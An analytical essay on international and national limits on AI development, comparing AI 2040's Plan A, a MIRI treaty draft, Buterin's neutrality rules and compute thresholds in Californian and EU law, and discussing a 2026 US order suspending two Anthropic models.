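The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A in a year-by-year scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* favors this over a complete halt (Plan S) because the team expects any treaty to collapse eventually, and would rather use the time to make AI safer than restart the race later under worse conditions. The team isn't certain about this, and one member wrote in the discussion of *ai 2040 plan a* that Plan S "might even be better".

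Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, calls the deal "trustless" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, meaning that each side would be safe even if the other tried as hard as it could to cheat. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, then move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Plan A estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

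The two governments would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The plan therefore relies partly on capability thresholds, which require judgement. Its economic limit is more numerical. According to Rodriguez and Cox, countries would use a cap-and-trade scheme for compute to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Buterin and Weyl would count that limit as a single setting.

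Plan A deals with the newcomer's problem better than the MIRI draft does. It would require companies to publish their research, so any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that Plan A forecasts about ten companies in three to six countries with at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. He is less confident, because a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the requirement to publish.

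An equal ceiling still helps whichever country is behind. Alexander thinks China would accept one partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would see it that way. It estimates the American lead at perhaps eight months, leaves open whether that lead will grow, and notes that China leads in batteries, robots and electricity. Doubt about who is winning makes a deal harder to sell in Beijing, but it would also make an equal ceiling look fairer. If neither government knows which of them will be ahead in 2032, both are behind something like the veil of ignorance and can't easily tailor the ceiling to their own positions.

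### What happens when the two governments disagree

Plan A discourages cheating with a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, China would build its new data centres in Canada, within easy reach of American forces, and America would build its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of China. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips rather than let its rival seize them. The off switch in the chips would reinforce the threat, because American chips would need regular encrypted permission from China, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Forethought says the threat matters because, if the deal failed and the data centres survived, the extra computing power could make AI advance much faster than if there had never been a deal.

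Both sides face the same threat on paper, but carrying it out might hurt one more than the other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the possibility that China's economy will depend less on AI chips than America's. If so, China could start a round of mutual destruction and lose less than America. An American official who foresaw this would have good reason not to sign.

The same critic's main objection is that Plan A says a lot about how each side can watch and punish the other but very little about how they would decide what to ban. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries. In the scenario, a practice is generally expected to be banned if most nations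 think it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, which is supposed to give weaker countries a better way to settle disputes than a contest of power.

A member of the Plan A team replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the current race, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. This reasonably defends the plan's overall value. But a company can't tell in advance from "bargaining clout" what it will be allowed to do, so on this point Plan A has no rule for an outsider to judge.

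The MIRI draft requires its two leading governments to agree before the cap can change permanently, so the published cap stays in force if they deadlock. Under Plan A, a deadlock over a research method apparently leaves the method legal unless one side is willing to threaten the whole deal. The MIRI default is more predictable, but it also lets either government keep an outdated cap in place.

Both plans assume that the signatories can keep their promises. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an American president can't simply reorganise the industry. Private companies own the laboratories, courts protect their property, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The Chinese government would have to consider whether the next president or Congress would keep to the ceiling.

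### The charge of a surveillance state

Alexander answers part of this charge with his comparison to controlled medicines. In his July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he adds that the United States already has rules much like the ones critics fear. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identity, certify the physical security of the sites where the chips end up, and have an outside laboratory test the chips. Alexander knows of nobody who attacked Plan A as dystopian and also objected to those rules.

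He admits that the plan has drawbacks. After 2030, it would ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He expects that enforcing the ban would not require searching people's computers, because the few large companies able to train such models would stop.

The best reply concerns what people do with AI rather than who owns the chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that if nearly all AI runs in inspected data centres, and people use AI to run businesses and plan political campaigns, governments will have physical access to most of what matters. Plan A calls for "zero data retention", under which companies keep no record of consumers' conversations, but guarantees it for only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have weaker, probabilistic protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. If developers used all of that capacity,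 about one millionth of it would have guaranteed privacy.

The Plan A team answered that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, with Plan S as the only serious exception. It also said that Plan A would work "OK" without the open-weight ban and with far more private computing. The plan would be better if its text included this large concession. One commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A instead of the same plan without the privacy rules. Both governments would gain from dropping those rules, and they would be the only parties with a vote.

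Critics also doubt that regulators can separate AI chips from ordinary ones. Alexander relies on the H100's high price to tell them apart, but Scher and colleagues concede that there is no "bright line" between them. A good gaming card has much less memory than an H100 but does the same sort of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues' draft mostly avoids the problem by counting total computing capacity, so a manufacturer can't escape the rule by relabelling its chips, as it might if the rule covered only "industrial" hardware.

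This approach burdens some people who have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a gaming card has a tenth of an H100's capacity. An animation studio with 200 of these cards in one building would have 20 H100-equivalents, so on a literal reading of the draft it would have to register and accept monitoring even if it had never trained a model. The rule would be even-handed but inconvenient, and the obvious remedy of exempting animation studios would give officials another boundary to enforce.

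### Equal for the signatories, unequal for everyone else

How well the two plans meet Buterin's first rule, no named parties, depends on which countries one compares. Both plans are close to neutral between the United States and China, because each government faces the same ceiling and has the same veto. They are less neutral toward other countries, which would live under rules that name those two governments as their managers.

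| | MIRI draft (Plan S) | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a special role | The United States and China govern the treaty | The United States and China control the ceiling; Canada and Mongolia host the data centres |
| How the limits change | The two governments must agree | The governments bargain, with no voting rule |
| What other members get | Access to monitored chips and a right to suggest changes | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates |

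In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the treaty. Its only initial members are the United States and China, which may admit others. The council can amend any article by consensus, and its amendments bind every member country. Other members may recommend amendments, but the council "is not obligated to adopt them". In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the training limits alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This time limit is a good safeguard of the kind Buterin recommended, though the council appoints this official and can dismiss them.

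The inequality extends to everyday enforcement. A French university planning a training run of 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, but France would have no such power over American or Chinese runs. Surprise inspections also need the council's consensus, and members can vote on inspections of their own sites. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in Indonesia, it would need only China's agreement to make Indonesia open the site within 24 hours. But the United States could block an inspection if Indonesia suspected a hidden data centre in Nevada.

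Countries that refused to join would do worse. Members could not normally sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If one of them appeared to be building superintelligence, any member could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, a military strike. The draft allows the same responses against members that break the rules, but the council decides whether a strike was justified, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A member may leave after twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

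Taiwan's position is especially awkward because it produces most of the world's AI chips, but its diplomatic status makes signing the treaty difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections without joining. Taiwan would then take on some of the heaviest obligations in the world without a seat among the treaty's members.

Plan A is more generous to other countries but gives them hardly more power. In Astral Codex Ten's introduction, Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and their inclusion "a nice gesture". Canada and Mongolia would receive money and jobs, but the plan puts data centres there because a great power could easily invade. If the deal collapsed, the fight over the data centres would be on their territory.

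Scher and colleagues defend the two-country council as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". No cap can work without the United States and China, and a small council can act quickly. This is a good argument for giving each of them a veto, but not for letting them rewrite the treaty without anyone else's consent. An amendment could require the agreement of both governments and a majority of the other members. Both great powers would keep their vetoes, and the thirty-day emergency power would still allow a fast response. It would be harder to stop council members from blocking inspections of their own sites, since a government that doesn't trust its rival's promises is unlikely to sign a treaty that lets other countries inspect its sites against its will.

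## Two cases against the test: no limit is neutral, and neutrality matters less than judgement

The soft pause and both treaty plans each fail to meet at least one of Buterin's four rules. Decentralists, who want control of powerful technology spread widely, often conclude that no limit on AI can be neutral and that governments shouldn't impose any. Other critics think neutrality is the wrong standard. They would let officials use their judgement, because AI changes too fast for a fixed rule, and rely on courts and legislatures to keep them honest.

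### The order that switched off two models

The decentralists' best recent evidence is a US government order of 12 June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

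An export rule about foreigners had therefore taken a product away from Americans as well. The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* quotes two men who want AI to run on networks of independently owned machines that nobody can switch off. Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, said people's access to AI was "at will", meaning companies and governments could end it whenever they liked. Illia Polosukhin, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind modern language models, said the government had shown it could ban any American internet product "on the whim".

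Brukhman and Polosukhin also have money in such networks. The price of Bittensor, the largest token tied purely to decentralised AI, rose by as much as 30 percent within twelve hours of the shutdown. Their stake doesn't make them wrong, but a sceptical observer who asks who gains from limits should also ask who gains from having none.

### Why a ceiling favours whoever is already above it

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, makes a more specific complaint about ceilings. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), he predicted that the United States would soon ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models much more capable than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Some closed models had already passed that level. He expected the government to raise the ceiling much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly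 because their makers lobby better.

A rule could have this effect without mentioning open models. Suppose a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. Anthropic could comply, as it showed in June. The developer of an open-weight model could not, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can get around such a model's safeguards by training it further. The law would ban open-weight release even though it named no company.

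The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), from 25 companies and organisations including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, accepts that releasing a model's weights is hard to reverse, but still asks policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions. It argues that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

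A law can burden one group more than another and still be fair. The withdrawal law would fall hardest on open models because nobody can undo a mistake with them, which is also what makes them riskier. It would be unfair if it stopped open models that were no more dangerous than the closed ones it allowed. Lambert thinks this is likely, since outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it to a small group. He also points out that a criminal could easily download a model that was banned in America but legal in China. He concludes that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, so his argument counts against a national ceiling more than against a treaty.

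A ceiling can also affect how countries rank against each other. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against any American pause by citing the risk of falling behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the Chinese won't pause" and reports his view that nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead.

### Will the machinery keep to its purpose?

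Decentralists also fear that governments will find new uses for whatever they build to enforce a limit. Séb Krier, who worked for the British government in 2018, made this argument against Plan A, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him at length. He objects that monitoring devices on data-centre networks and the power to shut down 90 percent of training compute would give the state tools for repression. He says the plan's checks would catch countries that break the deal but wouldn't stop officials from abusing it. In his reading of history, state machinery has enabled more horrors than commerce has.

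Buterin shares part of this worry. He argues that the central authority is often the source of the danger, and gives Covid as an example. Research funded by several large governments may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A central AI authority could similarly fund a dangerous project or cling to a mistaken view of the risks.

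A slippery-slope argument has to explain why anyone would take the next step, and the explanation here is fairly plausible. Registers, inspectors and off switches cost a lot to set up but little to use again, and a crisis gives officials a reason to use them. If the chance that a government uses them for a new purpose is 5 percent a year, the chance that this happens is about 10 percent within two years and about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) within ten. A short-lived limit therefore carries much less of this risk than a permanent one, provided that legislators don't renew it out of habit.

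In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates a rule's direct effects from the effects of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine stops people from getting cocaine, but enforcing it has also led to no-knock raids, street searches and violent cartels. He expects enforcing chip rules to have few such effects because only a handful of large companies make AI chips. This is a good reason to think enforcement wouldn't spread into people's homes, but it is less reassuring about whether a government would misuse its power over those companies.

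Plan A answers that the government already has this power. A president can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the government direct private industry, or can block its products with export controls. Plan A also says that officials can already look inside data centres, and that the monitoring devices would let the public and foreign governments see the same things. The June order supports this answer, since the government needed no new AI law to switch off Fable. But that order affected two models from one company, whereas a halt built into chips could stop every company at once.

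### Who gains if there is no limit?

Rejecting every limit on AI development is an example of what Buterin called "neutrality maximalism", which gains "narrow-sense neutrality" but loses "broad-sense neutrality". A policy of no limits is neutral in the narrow sense because it treats all developers alike, but it is much less neutral in the broad sense because it does nothing for people who would bear the risks and have no say in what developers build.

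Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might need to slow AI down to survive. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, argues that their position for that case amounts to "our plan is to die". But he also worries that international limits will concentrate power, especially if they go beyond halting progress ("red-lighting") to approving further steps ("green-lighting"). A body that approves new models has to evaluate them, which might require member countries to share secret algorithms. A halt leaves its administrators with fewer decisions that could favour someone.

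A race without limits would also have winners. Alexander expects that, by default, one company would win AI the way Google won search, except that the prize could be all the income people now earn from work. Decentralised networks aren't in a good position to prevent this. In June 2026 the whole crypto AI sector was worth about $22 billion, roughly 2 percent of Anthropic's valuation, according to The Defiant. Jesus Rodriguez, who founded the crypto data firm Sentora, said the gap in quality between decentralised and centralised models had widened.

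The case for open weights has wealthy supporters too. Tim Scott (2026) reports in Truthout that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the open-weights letter by 3 August, including venture capital, investment and defence firms. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, so it has a financial interest in more people running them.

Some crypto investors don't want the most capable models to be available to everyone. Haseeb Qureshi of the venture firm Dragonfly compared the technology to a bazooka and said, "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos." Buterin expects that if decentralists ignore defence where attacking is easier than defending, the result will be either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in charge permanently. Removing every limit could therefore produce the central authority that decentralists want to avoid.

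The June order also shows how governments act without a general rule. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by the leading companies. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but the order covered only its models. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A published limit of that kind would have been more neutral than the June order.

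### The case for rules that officials can change

Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo give the most practical defence of adaptable rules, in comments that LawAI published on California's draft AI report. They accept that any threshold is a little arbitrary, just as a speed limit could be 66 miles per hour instead of 65. They worry mainly that a fixed threshold will become wrong. It may burden large models that have turned out to be harmless, miss smaller ones that have become dangerous, or do both. They point out that the final version of SB 1047, the failed Californian bill, allowed no updates except an adjustment for inflation.

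Arnold and Bernardo recommend that legislators choose a competent body to make updates, give it data and expert help, and set a timetable for reviews. A purpose clause would limit what the body could change. For example, updates might cover only the most advanced models in some field and models that materially increase a stated risk. A regulator with powers over catastrophic risks then couldn't use those powers on ordinary chatbots. The public would also get notice of each change and a chance to comment.

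Some defenders of flexible regulation would start with how people use AI instead of how developers train it. SE Gyges, a blogger, supports this approach in *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*, and says the European Union's AI Act seems like a reasonable example. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring by governments, and sets conditions for others, such as hiring and credit scoring. Such rules can track harm more closely than a compute threshold. A small program that unfairly rejects job applicants may need more supervision than a huge model that forecasts the weather.

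Gyges would also let governments supervise the largest training runs, but expects people to accept this only if the rules are "even-handed and applied well". Gyges cites two warnings: many people see nuclear regulation as a way to kill projects with paperwork, and housing regulation as a way to enrich existing landlords. So even a writer who prefers to regulate how AI is used appeals to something like neutrality when discussing limits on training.

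The strongest reason for giving officials discretion is that no number can yet show how dangerous a model is. In a court hearing in July 2026, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If that is true, a simple rule will be easy to check but often measure the wrong thing. The June order can also count in favour of discretion. The government believed it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which no compute threshold would have detected, and Alexander reports that the government allowed the model back after Anthropic promised extra protections.

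Like Arnold and Bernardo, Krier would rather learn by trial and error than follow one large plan. They would have a public body do the learning, while he mostly trusts competing institutions to adapt, with precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases.

### Authorisation, accountability and appeal

In a long tradition of political theory, going back at least to John Locke's idea of government by consent, a rule's legitimacy depends instead on whether its makers had the right to make it, whether they have to answer for the results, and whether someone harmed by a decision can get an independent body to reverse it. A simple worldwide cap that two presidents imposed on everyone else would fail this test, while a licensing board with wide discretion could pass if an elected legislature created it and could remove its members, and if courts could overturn its decisions.

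Accountability matters for international plans as well. Plan A responds to worries about abuse by saying that all the evidence behind a ban would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. A further suggestion is that courts could step in if a regulator does a bad job. Publishing the evidence helps people spot a bad decision, but without an appeal they may have no way to change it.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much an appeal can achieve. In February 2026 the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Its rival OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. Six months later, as Huamani reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally. She found that the government wanted to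 make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it and had no clear basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

After the ruling, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. In late September a federal appeals court upheld a designation made under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with one of the three judges dissenting (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The technology trade association CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left government contractors uncertain.

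These cases were about what the government buys, and a limit on AI development would raise different legal questions. But they suggest two weaknesses in relying on appeals. Six months is a long time in AI, so a company could lose its market before a court rules in its favour. Judges also have to apply the law's wording, and a phrase such as "supply chain risk" leaves them a lot to interpret. A court could more easily decide whether a developer had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Courts can therefore hold officials to account more effectively when a rule is clear enough for a judge to tell whether an official has followed it.

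None of Buterin's four rules for credible neutrality gives a developer a way to challenge a mistake. If an inspector wrongly counted two small training runs as one large run, for example, the developer would need someone other than that inspector to correct the error. An AI limit should include a way to appeal even if its wording satisfies all four rules.

### Updating a rule for friends and against enemies

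Buterin wanted stable rules so that nobody could amend them to help friends or hurt enemies. Even a rule with a single number is more exposed to this than it looks. If officials can change a compute threshold, it may bind a smaller developer and spare a larger one, which a fixed threshold can't do.

Suppose one company plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in March, and a larger rival plans one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September. An official sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in January and raises it to 10²⁷ in June, so the rule binds the smaller company but not the larger one. Both versions of the rule are simple and name no company, and the official can justify the change by saying that the technology has advanced. If developers train at different times, an official who changes the threshold often enough can choose exactly which ones the rule binds.

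Arnold and Bernardo's safeguards would make this harder, but some of them still depend on trust. One of their sample purpose clauses would steer the regulator towards excluding models that it "confidently believes" pose little or no risk, and outsiders can't tell what the regulator believes. They also recommend exemptions, which can vary in who decides, what evidence is required, how long they last, how rigid the criteria are and whether they apply automatically. The options Arnold and Bernardo list for these five features allow 48 designs for a single exemption, and each choice is another chance to favour someone.

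The changes can favour the powerful even if everyone acts in good faith. Lambert quotes a report of a meeting on the government's review of new models. According to the report, a representative of Reflection AI, an American company working on open models, asked for exemptions for open models based on their capabilities. Such exemptions may be sensible policy, but an academic or a small foreign developer who wasn't at the meeting couldn't make a similar request. Regulators who meet the same companies repeatedly will probably learn most about those companies' problems.

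A notice period would reduce this risk. If changes took effect only after eighteen months, the official in the example would have to guess which companies would be training which models by then. But the notice period would also delay the response to a newly discovered danger. A law could allow faster emergency changes that lapse unless the legislature approves them, much as the MIRI draft does with its council. Officials could still use their judgement, but they would have to defend each emergency change soon afterwards.

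### The factual questions behind the dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much danger is worth accepting to avoid a powerful central authority. Four others are largely about facts, and resolving them would strengthen some positions and weaken others.

| Disputed question | Whose case is stronger if the answer is yes | Whose case is stronger if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
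| Can a threshold stay useful for years? | Supporters of fixed caps, who could leave officials little to decide | Arnold and Bernardo, who expect every threshold to become outdated |
| Can a licensing authority treat large companies, newcomers and open-weight developers even-handedly? | Defenders of official judgement, because licensing depends heavily on it | Lambert, who expects the better lobbyists to win |
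| Can outsiders check both the developers and the officials? | Plan A's authors, who rely on public evidence to restrain regulators | Krier, who expects the checks to miss abuse by the state |
| Does visible neutrality lead people to accept a rule? | Buterin, who thinks strangers need to see that a rule is fair | Theorists who think acceptance depends more on consent and accountability |

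## Can a threshold stay simple and stable while AI improves?

A fixed threshold leaves officials little to decide, but it works only while it still covers the models it was meant to cover. SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed after SB 1047 failed, took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. The rule was clear and public, and nobody had tampered with it, but within a year it was missing some of the models that legislators presumably had in mind.

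A capability threshold would follow the danger more closely, but somebody has to write the tests, and outsiders often can't check the results.

### The 2024 argument about counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard defence of compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can calculate compute cheaply and estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers.

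They note that an A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,000 of these chips running for a year, which is hard to do by accident or in secret.

Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve as an "initial filter" for choosing which models regulators examine, with capability tests rather than compute determining any further restrictions. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system as a way to protect small companies. Without a filter, every new model would need safety tests that only the largest developers could afford.

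Dean Ball, a policy writer, criticized compute thresholds the same year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He compared them with American banking law, which supervises banks more strictly once they hold enough capital. Banks want to grow, so they keep moving towards the threshold. But compute is a cost, so AI developers want to use less of it even without a legal reason to. Ball thought legislators had two options, both bad. They could keep raising the threshold, so that it covered only the largest companies while smaller ones built equally capable models with less compute. Or they could leave it unchanged, and it would eventually cover much of the industry.

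Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, objected that compute is a poor guide to a model's capability and a worse guide to its risk. Better data and training methods can improve a model without extra compute, and the harm it does also depends on where people use it. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) contrasts compute thresholds with thresholds for low birth weight, where doctors have good evidence linking the measurement to the harm.

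Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohere points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But Llama's training data contained about 15 trillion word fragments and Falcon's only 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times the compute. The example still supports Cohere, but much less strongly.

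Heim and Koessler had already conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy and that better algorithms would weaken it. They expected a gradual decline, so they disagreed with the critics largely about how fast it would happen.

### What the European and Californian laws count

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

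A firm can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission decides whether to accept them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object in time. The reasons the Act gives for changing it include better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

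California's law gives officials much less freedom. Under SB 53, nobody can exempt a model above 10²⁶ FLOP or add one below it, though the heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's disclosure.

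A sceptical outsider could therefore predict from a model's compute whether the Californian definition covers it. In Europe, the outsider would also have to predict how the Commission will judge the model. The Commission must publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, which helps people notice favouritism but doesn't tell a developer beforehand whether its own model will be listed.

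Both numbers also depend on which operations are counted. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, the first long stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training usually added about 1 percent more compute, and at most 14 percent among the large models they knew of. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. A recital in the European Act also includes the compute used to generate artificial training data.

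These differences can now determine which developers a law covers. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ on synthetic data. Its total is 6, 9 or 11 × 10²⁵ depending on the definition, and only the last exceeds 10²⁶. A single-number threshold is less simple than it looks if the drafters can also change what counts toward the total.

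### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) presents a statistical scale that compares models even if they were never given the same tests. It estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so matching last year's model takes about a sixth as much compute. At that rate, a level of capability that takes compute *C* today will take *C* ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years.

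| Years later | Compute for what once took 10²⁶ FLOP | A100 chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 47 |

After three years, a project that once needed a huge data centre could run on a few racks of machines. Lowering the threshold keeps dangerous models under the law, but it also covers university laboratories and small companies, whose machines are harder for inspectors to find.

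Kaplan's figures suggest that this drift has already reached the leading companies. He says algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one training run. Anthropic's total appears to match California's definition fairly well, since *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later training. backslashN worries about what the drift means for Plan A, which would publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch all the computers powerful enough to make them dangerous.

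Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He adds that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. A company's call for a rule is more convincing when the rule would bind the company itself. But if progress is sixfold a year, dividing the threshold by ten offsets only about fifteen months of it (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

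Differences in efficiency can also make a threshold less neutral between companies. If two companies build equally capable models, one with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other with 2 × 10²⁶, a threshold of 10²⁶ applies only to the second. The rule favours companies with the best secret algorithms, which may well be established leaders, over newcomers that need more chips to make up for worse methods.

It is unclear whether an updated threshold should be higher or lower. Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower it. They would raise it if regulators learned that models of a certain size were harmless, or if it started to burden developers with few resources. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope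 with many models above the threshold or raise it over time.

These recommendations conflict because they serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow, about fourfold a year by Heim and Koessler's estimate. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall about sixfold a year. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the first would rise to 6.4 × 10²⁷ after three years and the second would fall to 4.6 × 10²³, about 14,000 times lower. If legislators don't state which purpose the threshold serves, whoever updates it can make a respectable argument for moving it either way.

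### A threshold that falls by formula

A legislature that doesn't trust officials to update the threshold could write the updates into the law. The threshold after *t* years would be *T* ÷ *r*ᵗ, where *T* is the starting threshold and *r* is the yearly efficiency gain that the legislators assume. Anyone could work out in 2026 what the threshold would be in 2029, and no official could change it to favor a friend.

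Bitcoin has long used a similar automatic rule. Its miners have to solve a puzzle to add a block, and the target is one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, each computer on the network calculates how long they took and adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle. If they took one week, the difficulty doubles. A single adjustment can't change it by more than a factor of four. Mining hardware has become far faster since 2009, yet no committee has had to set the difficulty.

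The proposed AI formula has no feedback, which is Bitcoin's most useful feature. Bitcoin's software measures the result and corrects the difficulty, whereas the AI formula relies on a guess about future gains, and any error compounds. If legislators assume threefold yearly gains, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. If they assume tenfold gains, it falls to 10²³, which is 37 times lower.

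An assumption of sixfold gains could be too high or too low. If the true rate were threefold, the threshold after three years would cover models only as capable as those that once took an eighth of the original threshold's compute. The law would then apply to many developers whom nobody meant to cover. If the true rate were tenfold, developers could stay below the threshold while building models as capable as those that once took 4.6 times the original threshold's compute.

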